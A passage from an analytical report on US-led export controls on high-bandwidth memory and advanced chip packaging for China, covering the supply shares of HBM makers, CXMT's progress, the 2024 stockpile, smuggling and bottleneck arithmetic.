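HBM easily meets the condition of few suppliers. AI Frontiers puts SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron's combined share of HBM wafer production at 97%, so other suppliers would have to increase production by more than 3,200% to replace them. Redirecting those other suppliers' existing sales to China would hardly help it either, since the main ones are Chinese and already sell to Chinese companies.

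South Korea's two HBM makers earned 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If Micron alone stopped selling, the remaining suppliers would need to grow by just 22% to make up the loss. An HBM cut-off therefore depends more on South Korean companies than an EUV cut-off depends on any country except the Netherlands.

### The December 2024 control

The United States used its own law to restrict South Korean HBM. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that adding HBM to the list of advanced computing items brought foreign-made HBM under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies here because the factories use American technology. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists the HBM control first among eight major measures that Washington published on 2 December 2024.

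The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets the threshold by memory bandwidth density:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{gigabytes per second}}{\text{area in square millimetres}}>2$$

A stack of 100 square millimetres that moves 400 gigabytes a second has a density of 4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, so it comes under the control. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold. BIS chose density because designers could have avoided a limit on each stack's total speed by using more, smaller stacks. The threshold also applies to custom memory that does not follow industry standards.

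Exporters need a licence to send these stacks to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a company headquartered in one of them, wherever it operates. The US government is likely to refuse licences for Chinese companies, but to approve them for a foreign company's plant in China if neither the company nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries.

The HBM control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the module's main function is processing. BIS instead assesses the finished module's performance under its rules for AI chips. A stack's own base die does not count as a processor for this purpose.

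This creates a loophole, because a seller can attach HBM to a processor too weak to need a licence and the buyer can then remove the memory. AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies did this in late 2024 and early 2025, attaching Samsung stacks loosely to very simple processors. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, say they exposed the trade privately in late January 2025 and publicly later. They believe it has stopped, because the companies' revenues returned to normal.

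The exemption also means that a licence to sell an Nvidia H200 covers the 141 gigabytes of HBM inside it. AI Frontiers points out that H200s give Chinese companies fast memory without requiring them to import separate stacks. But that memory comes attached to Nvidia's processor, so it does not help Huawei make more chips of its own.

### South Korea's interests

In 2024 China was a major customer for HBM, particularly Samsung's. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold there because it had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips. A ban on these sales was therefore more costly for Samsung than for SK Hynix. The market has since changed. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US chip designers took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. While demand exceeds supply, South Korean companies lose few sales by turning Chinese buyers away.

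They have more to lose from American limits on their factories in China, which make other kinds of memory. SK Hynix's plant in Dalian makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. The company wanted to install American equipment there and use the extra revenue to help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the Commerce Department was reluctant to allow this because it feared the equipment would expand or upgrade Chinese production. Lee argues that Washington risks burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs.

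Chinese state media quickly took up the Dalian dispute. *Global Times* urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure, saying Washington was putting its geopolitical aims ahead of their commercial interests. The chipmakers' factories in China give both governments leverage over the companies, since Washington can refuse to license tools for the factories and Beijing controls the territory they are on. Washington increased its leverage in August 2025 by ending Samsung's and SK Hynix's exemption from seeking a license for each shipment. But the House version of the MATCH Act would exempt chip factories in China that foreign companies own and run, which would remove one likely South Korean objection to the bill.

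### CXMT's progress

The best Chinese substitute comes from CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, but reports of its progress in 2026 seem to conflict. In February, AI Frontiers wrote that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first produced in 2016. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported a plan to mass-produce HBM3 that year. By mid-year, Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* said CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to be ready in 2026.

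CXMT then appeared to jump a generation. In August, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* relayed a report that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E and planned to expand production in 2027. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory.

Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (October 2026) makes this jump look less dramatic. One person familiar with the tests said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT still expected to begin limited production within two months, at a higher price than foreign competitors charge. These details come from unnamed sources, but they fit the earlier reports of trouble with HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4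 and sending customers samples of HBM4's successor.

At a yield of 25%, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to produce the same amount of usable memory, if both fit the same number of dies on a wafer. Estimates of how many AI chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two.

| Estimate for 2026 | HBM stacks | AI chips they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million, from CXMT | 250,000 to 300,000 |
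| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | About 7 million, from all Chinese makers | About 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | – | About 240,000, all Huawei's |

AI Frontiers calls its 7 million units dies, but it divides them by eight per chip, so it must mean stacks. Its estimate also allows for 30% of packaged chips to fail. Epoch AI counts chips that need only four stacks each, so its figure implies much less memory than the other two. Reporters have since described delays and low yields, which make the lower estimates more believable.

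China's position should improve considerably after 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' projections that CXMT's HBM production will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. HBM therefore fits the condition of having no substitutes quite well for now, but will probably fit it less well by the end of the decade.

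### Doing without HBM

Huawei has also designed around the shortage. Its Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different Huawei-branded memory. The 950DT has fast memory comparable to HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something like LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM.

The last column of this table shows how long each chip would take to read 100 gigabytes.

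| Chip | Memory | Terabytes per second | Time to read 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 1.6 | 63 ms |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Mostly foreign HBM2E | 3.2 | 31 ms |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Similar to HBM | 4 | 25 ms |
| Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 8 | 13 ms |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 22 | 5 ms |

The 950PR reads data from memory at 40% of the 950DT's speed, so it would take about two and a half times as long to write an answer if memory were the only limit. Huawei therefore intends it for reading prompts, where memory speed matters less, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The design is sensible, and Nvidia sells a chip with similar memory speed, the RTX Pro 6000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that half will be 950PRs.

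Ordinary memory is therefore a fair substitute for high-bandwidth memory in some of the work, but a poor one in the rest. Patel and colleagues consider ordinary memory unsuitable for running leading language models at scale, or for training them with modern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many trial answers.

### Keeping track of HBM

HBM is even harder to track after a sale than a finished AI chip. A stack covers about a square centimetre, companies ship them by the million, and the buyer never needs the maker to service one. However, there are few large legitimate buyers, and a stack is useless until someone packages it with a processor. Anyone who wants to track HBM can therefore monitor the packaging plants.

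The December 2024 rule makes an exception for slower stacks, those with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A seller from the United States or a listed allied country can supply them for use in China without a licence if the finished chip stays below the limits for AI chips.

1. The chip's designer must buy the HBM directly. Distributors cannot use the exception.
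2. The seller must ship the stacks straight to the packaging plant.
3. A plant belonging to an American or allied company confirms in writing that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks inside.
4. If the count of returned stacks is off by more than 1%, the seller must stop further shipments to that designer or plant until it has an explanation. If it can't resolve the discrepancy, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of discovering it.

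The allowance is fairly strict. On an order of 100,000 stacks, 1% is 1,000, enough for 125 chips with eight stacks each. But the exception covers only companies that cooperate. Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

Epoch AI tried to estimate HBM smuggling from the monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors that allegedly took part. It treated sales above their normal level as smuggled HBM and concluded that smuggling could supply enough HBM for about 80,000 Huawei chips in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative because a distributor's revenue can rise for many other reasons.

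### The stockpile of 2024

The largest known flow of HBM to China came just before the control took effect. BIS published the rule on 2 December 2024, but exporters did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates.

Published accounts use several totals, which fit together as follows.

| Stacks | What Patel and colleagues count |
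|---|---|
| 7 million | Samsung's deliveries between the announcement and the deadline |
| 11.4 million | All of Samsung's direct deliveries to China, including the 7 million |
| 13 million | Deliveries from all suppliers and by all routes, including the 11.4 million |

The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* repeats these figures. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all 13 million stacks to Samsung, with 7 million in the final month and 6 million before it. Patel and colleagues attribute only 4.4 million of those 6 million to direct sales from Samsung, and the other 1.6 million to other suppliers or routes. Their version is more convincing because it explains the difference, and because teardowns have found both SK Hynix and Samsung memory in Huawei's chips.

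Epoch AI also gives a figure of 7 million stacks for December 2024 and values them at about $1.4 billion, or $200 each. All these accounts seem to be based on Patel and colleagues' estimate, so their agreement does not confirm it.

Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the 7 million could supply 875,000 chips and the full 13 million about 1.6 million, if every chip survived packaging. Epoch AI makes a more cautious calculation. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and that 80% of packaged chips worked. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used the memory for about 300,000 of its older 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. That would have taken

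$$\frac{300{,}000\times4+610{,}000\times8}{0.8}=7.6\text{ million stacks}$$

The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to last into 2026.

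The new rule did not yet bind Samsung in December 2024, so most Chinese companies could still buy HBM lawfully. Huawei was an exception because the 2020 rule already required a supplier using American technology to get a licence to sell chips that it knew were for Huawei. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on. The stockpile therefore built up partly because the new rule came too late and partly because the final user went unidentified, much as in TSMC's deliveries to Sophgo.

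### Gaps in the equipment controls

Critics worry most about the machines that China needs to make its own HBM. The table below comes from a survey of chip-stacking tools that Epoch AI compiled to study Huawei's plans for stacked processors. Making HBM requires most of the same steps.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
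| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning the wafer | Disco, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Cutting out the dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials, EV Group | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, without the solder bumps that most HBM uses today. AI Frontiers expects it to be critical for future generations of HBM and wants the United States to control the machines used for it. Besi, a Dutch company that makes them, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter, although Chinese companies may have bought some of its machines for products other than HBM. Patel and colleagues note that the United States restricts advanced machines for solder-bump bonding from the South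 Korean company Hanmi, but they say older machines can do the same job more slowly at little extra cost.

AI Frontiers and Patel and colleagues both want BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List. BIS left it off in December 2024. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. Patel and colleagues also favour equipment controls that cover the whole country. They say listing CXMT alone would not be enough, because the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are learning to do the stacking for it.

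AI Frontiers also recommends that future rules take effect with almost no warning, even if some allies have not yet agreed. It accepts that this would lose some allied support, which could matter a great deal for equipment controls. If Washington stops Lam from selling an etching machine and Japan does nothing, CXMT can order one from Tokyo Electron. Washington could remove Japan's exemption from the foreign direct product rule, but AI Frontiers calls this a last resort. Japanese law also makes it difficult for Tokyo to restrict sales to a single company.

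Tighter equipment controls would also take time to work. AI Frontiers cites an analysis finding that CXMT has probably bought enough machines to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, so a ban would mainly limit its later expansion. Tom's Hardware reports that three Chinese companies, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing machines for assembling HBM. A ban would give them more customers. It would also reduce CXMT's output of ordinary DRAM, which uses many of the same machines and is already in short supply.

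Despite the gaps, the controls have made HBM scarcer and more expensive in China. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. Patel and colleagues also point to the 2025 trade talks, in which Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

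## Advanced packaging tested against the conditions

A Chinese company that has logic dies and HBM can have them packaged in China. This makes advanced packaging the weakest chokepoint of the four stages, even though shortages of it have limited the world's output of AI chips. Epoch AI dates the worst shortage to late 2024 and early 2025.

### How CoWoS works

Packagers put an interposer between the dies and the substrate because the substrate alone cannot hold enough connections. If the solder bumps that join two surfaces sit on a square grid, $p$ micrometres apart, the number per square millimetre is

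$$n=\left(\frac{1000}{p}\right)^2$$

SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of a leading Chinese packager, gives a minimum spacing of 20 micrometres for its finest bumps and 130 micrometres for those in its large substrate packages. These spacings work out to 2,500 and 59 connections per square millimetre, respectively.

A CoWoS module takes shape in five steps.

1. The factory makes interposers on a silicon wafer. It etches holes partway through the silicon, fills them with copper and adds fine wiring on top. A large interposer is bigger than the area a lithography machine can print at once, so the factory has to join several exposures without a visible seam in the wiring.
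2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the interposers and bond them through the tiny bumps.
3. The factory fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds its back until the copper in the holes shows.
4. It cuts the wafer into modules and bonds each one to a substrate.
5. It tests the finished modules under power. SJ Semiconductor is developing equipment to test chips that draw up to 1,200 watts.

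Work on the interposer wafer needs the most skill. Silicon and the other materials expand by different amounts when heated, so a large, thin interposer tends to bend, and some bumps then fail to connect. Mistakes are also expensive because a ruined module usually wastes good dies and memory. A module with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks has ten parts to attach, so errors compound as they do in an HBM stack. A success rate of 99.5% per part gives a yield of 95%, while 97.8% gives only 80%, the figure Epoch AI assumes for Huawei.

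### A shortage without a chokepoint

At the worst of the shortage, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Epoch AI says the shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded, and memory became the tighter limit.

Advanced packaging was in short supply again in 2026. In June, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce put the shortfall at about 20% and expected it to halve by the end of the year (*TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%*, 2026). Nvidia had reportedly reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's packaging capacity (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs*, 2026).

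A shortage like this hurts whichever customers are last in TSMC's queue. The US government cannot use it to choose who goes without, because a Chinese designer that uses a Chinese packager does not need TSMC's packaging capacity.

The shortage also depends heavily on demand. In 2025 DIGITIMES thought a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely, partly because US controls would reduce exports of AI chips to China, but demand elsewhere more than made up for this. Supply can also grow quickly, so advanced packaging is unlikely to be a lasting chokepoint. TSMC's monthly packaging capacity should reach 130,000 to 140,000 wafers by the end of 2026, about nine times its level three years earlier. TrendForce cites equipment vendors who say that CoWoS lines cost less per unit of capacity than leading-edge fabrication because they do not need EUV machines, which cost over $150 million each.

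### Suppliers and the governments behind them

TrendForce's June figures for 2026 are 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for TSMC and another 50,000 to 60,000 for its contract packagers, so TSMC has about 70% of the total. The main contract packagers are ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, both Taiwanese, and Amkor of the United States. Samsung and Intel have their own advanced packaging.

TSMC has long licensed these contract packagers to bond interposers to substrates, but it kept most of the harder work on the interposer wafer for itself. In August 2026 TrendForce reported that TSMC had decided to outsource much more of that work. ASE and SPIL are also building their own lines for it with backing from customers such as AMD. Under that arrangement, TSMC would make a chip designer's logic wafers, which would then go directly to ASE or SPIL for all of the packaging. These changes make TSMC less dominant,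 but the capacity stays within the American-led coalition.

China's share of the world market is small. TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Chinese firm SJ Semiconductor had about 8% of the market for 2.5D packaging, which places chips side by side and includes CoWoS. The coalition therefore has roughly 90%, which would meet Fishman's standard for a chokepoint.

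However, SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of the Chinese market. Foreign packagers had at most the other 15%, and SJ Semiconductor could replace that by growing 18%. The coalition's share of the world market is a very poor guide to its leverage here, because a cut-off can only take away what the target buys from the coalition.

Jurisdiction is also more complicated than for lithography, because packaging companies often own plants in other countries. Amkor has a factory in Shanghai. The Chinese packager JCET has plants in Singapore and South Korea, and Tongfu, another Chinese packager, has majority control of two former AMD plants, one in Suzhou and one in Penang, Malaysia. Washington can give Amkor orders about its Shanghai factory, but the building and its workers are under Chinese jurisdiction. South Korea likewise has jurisdiction over JCET's plant there.

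The United States tried to restrict the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor by putting it on the Entity List in December 2020, but the company's revenue still quadrupled between 2022 and 2025, from 1.6 billion to 6.5 billion yuan. The company warns investors that its suppliers might not be able to keep getting US licences, which implies that some have been getting them. Its growth is therefore good evidence that the listing did not work, but weaker evidence that a stricter policy would have failed.

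### What Chinese packagers can do

SMIC and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014, and a Chinese state investment fund backs it, according to TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026). The company says its interposer technology is in large-scale production and not a generation behind the world leaders. It has an interest in saying so, but some of its figures allow a rough check of the claim.

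SJ Semiconductor's largest interposers in production are about three times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. That area is at most 858 square millimetres, so the interposers can reach about 2,570. This is big enough for a chip like Huawei's Ascend 910C, since two logic dies of 650 square millimetres each and eight HBM stacks of 100 each cover 2,100. Nvidia's B300 would only just fit, because each of its two dies is close to the size of a full exposure. Future chips will probably need more room. In the first half of 2026, SJ Semiconductor finished developing a process for packages twice as large, but has not yet put it into mass production.

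SJ Semiconductor's planned capacity also looks sufficient for now. Chen and Chen (2025), in *半导体材料跟踪点评*, a note from a Chinese brokerage, give a target of 16,000 wafers a month for two multi-chip packaging projects, or 192,000 a year. With 16 large modules on each wafer and a yield of 80%, that would be about 2.5 million modules a year, against the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This comparison favors SJ Semiconductor because it assumes that both projects run at full capacity and package only large AI chips.

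Yield is the biggest unknown, and published estimates of Chinese output rely on analysts' assumptions about it. SJ Semiconductor says it leads in several techniques that affect yield, but it does not report the yield of its AI modules.

Its recent results suggest that the supply of materials, rather than packaging skill, is holding Chinese production back. Revenue from multi-chip packaging grew by only 2.6% in the first half of 2026, although the company says demand was growing. It describes the supply of "core materials" for this packaging as tight, and extra packaging lines would not have solved that problem, whatever the materials are.

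SJ Semiconductor also depends heavily on one buyer, which provided 74.4% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to its stock-market listing notice, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026). The notice does not name the buyer, though Huawei is an obvious candidate.

Designers can avoid some of the hardest steps. In fan-out packaging, layers of fine wiring in a polymer replace the silicon interposer, so the packager does not have to etch and fill holes through silicon. The connections are less dense, but a packager can add small silicon bridges only where two dies need them. According to ASE figures cited by TrendForce, ASE's version has about 50 times the connection density of traditional packaging, or over 200 times when bridges are added. SJ Semiconductor has made small trial batches of its fan-out design and tested the whole process for the version with bridges.

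Huawei's Ascend 950PR may avoid the problem more simply. It probably doesn't use HBM, so it may not need an interposer to connect its processor and memory.

### The packager as a witness

A packager can recognise an AI chip more easily than a foundry can, which is why BIS relies on allied packaging houses to vouch for chips under its due diligence rule. The packager can count the HBM stacks as well as the dies, and if it also tests the module, it may be able to measure the chip's speed.

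The packager may not know who will use the chip, and it helps only if it is willing to report what it finds. A packager joined TSMC's dies to South Korean memory for Huawei's Ascend processors, but the public learned about the dies only from a teardown. A Chinese packager working for Huawei has no reason to alert Washington, so the coalition loses its best source of information whenever the dies and memory go to China separately.

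More outsourcing could cause a milder version of this problem among allies. If AMD's suppliers send wafers from TSMC directly to ASE, TSMC no longer sees the finished module, so export officials would depend less on TSMC's records and more on ASE's.

Chinese packaging capacity is easier to track than Huawei's private factories. SJ Semiconductor has had to publish its revenue, dependence on large customers, research projects and construction plans since it listed its shares in April 2026. Companies can make themselves look better than they are in these reports, but outsiders can compare the claims from one report to the next.

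### The tools behind packaging

If Chinese companies can package AI chips, the machines they use may be a better control point. Packaging needs much of the same equipment as HBM, and the controls have the same gaps. Restrictions on thinning machines are limited, and there are none on machines for cutting, hybrid bonding and inspection. The makers are also spread across Japan (Disco, Accretech and Panasonic), the Netherlands (Besi), Austria (EV Group), Israel (Camtek) and the United States (Applied Materials, KLA and Onto Innovation).

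SJ Semiconductor is also on the Entity List, so KLA needs a licence to sell it an inspection machine even if the machine is not on a control list. A Japanese or Dutch toolmaker needs no US licence unless its machine comes under US rules in some other way. An effective cut-off would therefore need the cooperation of at least Japan and the Netherlands, and perhaps of several smaller suppliers' governments. In 2024 TechPowerUp named GPTC, which makes wafer-cleaning and other wet-processing equipment, as a supplier to both ASE and Chinese packagers.

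Thinning and cutting machines look like the best place to start with export controls, because Disco is a leading supplier of both and Japan could control its exports directly. SJ Semiconductor seems to have noticed the danger and is testing Chinese machines for grinding and cutting wafers, with one of these projects already in trial production. But packagers of ordinary chips use the same kinds of machines, so a broad ban would affect far more than AI, and a narrow one would again depend on knowing what each factory makes.

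### Should the coalition control packaging?

The best argument for controls is that packaging can make up for some of China's weakness in fabrication. Large dies are more likely than small ones to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, a die of area $A$ has a yield of $e^{-DA}$, where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. Halving the die therefore changes the yield from $Y$ to $\sqrt{Y}$:

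$$\sqrt{0.40}\approx 0.63$$

At the 40% yield reported for Huawei's AI dies, splitting each die in two would give 58% more working silicon from the same wafer. Even if joining the halves ruined 5% of the modules, the gain would be about 50%. SJ Semiconductor calls multi-chip packaging the most practical way for China to build powerful chips with its own processes. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) examines the same strategy, in which Huawei would combine smaller dies with advanced packaging while SMIC expanded.

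Asia Times argues that China's large market presence and sophisticated technology in packaging make it relatively immune to American restrictions. This seems right for the packaging that Chinese AI chips use today. A ban on foreign packaging services would have little effect, and a ban on tools would leave existing lines running while giving Chinese toolmakers new customers.

Tool controls could have more effect on the next factories. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten major Chinese projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan. Some are for car chips and other uses, but JCET's 7.8-billion-yuan plant in Shanghai is mainly for AI servers and other powerful computers. It should start production in the second half of 2028, so JCET probably hasn't bought most of the machines yet.

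## How control of one stage depends on control of the others

China cannot finish most of its AI chips without advanced packaging, but a ban on foreign packaging services would do it almost no harm because Chinese companies can do the work. Losing foreign HBM does it great harm. The four conditions explain part of this difference, and the rest depends on which input China is shortest of.

### The stages side by side

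The table grades each stage for a cut-off aimed at China, as things stood in late 2026.

| Stage | Few suppliers | Allied jurisdiction | No substitutes | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV tools | Strong: only ASML | Strong: Dutch licences, American light source | Partial: repeated DUV exposures work, at a high cost | Strong: few, huge machines that need constant service |
| Immersion DUV tools | Strong: ASML, with Nikon far behind | Partial: allies license some models and oppose a wider ban | Strong for now: Chinese machines are still in testing | Partial: the machine is easy to find, but its use is not |
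| Leading-edge fabrication | Strong: mostly TSMC | Strong: US rules cover TSMC and Samsung | Partial: SMIC makes 7-nanometre dies at low yields | Partial: customers can hide who they buy for |
| HBM | Strong: three companies | Strong: US rules cover South Korean stacks | Strong for now: CXMT is only starting | Weak: small, numerous and easy to store |
| Advanced packaging | Partial: few worldwide, but China mostly uses its own | Partial: plants and owners are often in different countries | Weak: Chinese packagers can do the work | Partial: good only if the packager cooperates |

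Adding up the grades overstates the leverage that packaging provides. If strong counts as 2, partial as 1 and weak as 0, EUV scores 7, packaging scores 3, and the other three score 6 each. Packaging gets nearly half of EUV's score, although cutting off packaging services would achieve almost nothing.

Multiplying works better, because one failure can cancel everything else. The share of an input that the target loses is roughly

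$$\text{share lost}=c\times j\times o\times(1-r)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the target's supply that comes from coalition companies, and $j$ is the fraction of those sales that the coalition's governments can and will forbid. $o$ is the fraction of forbidden sales that do not reach the target, and $r$ is the fraction of the loss that the target replaces in time.

If all four factors are 0.8, the target loses 41% of its supply. If the first three are 1 and the last is 0.2, the sum is the same (3.2), but the target loses only 20%. If the target can replace everything, it loses nothing, however high the other three factors are. For packaging, $c$ was at most about 0.15, and Chinese packagers could soon have replaced even that.

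The factors also affect one another. An effective cut-off raises the price of the banned item, which attracts smugglers and lowers $o$. This seems to be happening with HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that sellers move the memory into China through Hong Kong and attached to decoy processors. Patel and colleagues thought the decoy trade had stopped in 2025, so it has either resumed or never fully stopped.

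### The scarcest input sets the output

An AI chip needs its parts in fixed proportions, so spare dies are useless without memory to go with them. Economists call such inputs complements. For a chip with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, yearly output is

$$N=\min\left(\frac{\text{good dies}}{2},\ \frac{\text{stacks}}{8},\ \text{packaging capacity}\right)$$

A hypothetical country has 1.6 million good dies, 4 million stacks and packaging capacity for 1 million modules a year. For simplicity, we assume every module works.

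| Input | Yearly supply | Chips it allows | Chips it allows after losing a fifth | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1.6 million | 800,000 | 640,000 | 0 |
| HBM stacks | 4 million | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Packaging | 1 million modules | 1 million | 800,000 | 0 |

The country makes 500,000 chips because it runs out of memory first. Losing a fifth of its memory stacks would cut output by 100,000 chips. Its die supply would have to fall by more than 37.5%, or its packaging by more than half, before output dropped.

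A reserve of 1 million stacks would postpone the loss by 15 months, because the cut removes 800,000 stacks a year.

The country can also design chips that use fewer HBM stacks. If each chip needs only four, 4 million stacks are enough for a million chips, and the supply of dies limits production to 800,000. Huawei has done something like this. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DTs of 2026 have four stacks each, and the 950PR probably has no HBM.

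Huawei has also made its dies smaller. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the change because of SMIC's yield. If 40% of the larger dies work and defects are scattered randomly, about 58% of the smaller ones would work, and a wafer would produce about 80 good dies instead of about 30. Smaller dies ease a shortage of dies, but each has less room for circuits, so Huawei may need more chips, and more memory, for the same amount of computing.

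The opposite approach is to put more computing power next to each gigabyte of memory. Easing a bottleneck at one stage tends to put more pressure on another. Epoch AI points out that this approach would take more silicon per chip and could shift the bottleneck to SMIC.

### What limited the world's AI chips in 2025

The same reasoning applies to the companies that can buy from TSMC and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component the four leading US designers used. For each component, the calculation is

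$$\text{share used}=\frac{\text{chips made}\times\text{amount per chip}\div\text{yield}}{\text{world supply}}$$

1. For chips made, Epoch AI starts from estimates of quarterly sales. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, and those they wrote off because of export controls.
2. It converts chips into wafers, packaging and memory using each model's specifications. It allows for failed packages, which waste good dies and memory.
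3. For the supply of logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up for other manufacturers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, $8 billion of 3-nanometre revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives 400,000 wafers from TSMC and about 445,000 worldwide. For HBM, it divides a memory company's revenue by that company's market share. For packaging, it uses analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity.
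4. It repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and reports the median.

Epoch AI also has to match each chip to the quarter when making its parts used capacity. The last column below shows how long before the chip's sale that happened.

| Component | Four designers' share, 2025 | Nvidia alone | Assumed lag (range) |
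|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 90% | 69% | 8 weeks (8–16) |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 59% | 8 weeks (6–10) |
| 3- to 5-nanometre wafers | 10% | 7% | 10 weeks (8–14) |

Epoch AI's shorter account gives 12% for logic wafers, mainly because it assumes a 16-week lag. It therefore compares the chips with wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025, when world output was smaller than in calendar 2025.

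A high share does not prove that a component was scarce, because almost nobody outside AI buys HBM or CoWoS, and AI companies would use most of the supply even in a glut. Changes in share over time are better evidence. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, then between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and SK Hynix and Micron sold out for the year.

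Logic wafers were also in short supply, but an AI designer could get more by outbidding phone makers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four designers together. Epoch AI expects phone makers to have fewer wafers left to bid for as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to 3 nanometres. The memory shortage should last longer. Samsung's chief financial officer expects it to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028, according to *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026).

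Epoch AI's quarterly figures also provide a rough check on the effect of the American HBM control. The value of HBM not attributed to the four designers fell from about $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling, to $940 million in the quarter after the control took effect. This remainder includes other companies' purchases, unused supply and errors in the estimates, so it cannot confirm the size of the stockpile, but a large fall at that time is consistent with the control reducing Chinese purchases.

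Some of the HBM that China could no longer buy went to American chip designers, which Epoch AI gives as one reason for Nvidia's growing share. The HBM control therefore gave the coalition's own companies more of the input they were about to need most, an advantage few other controls have.

### What limits China

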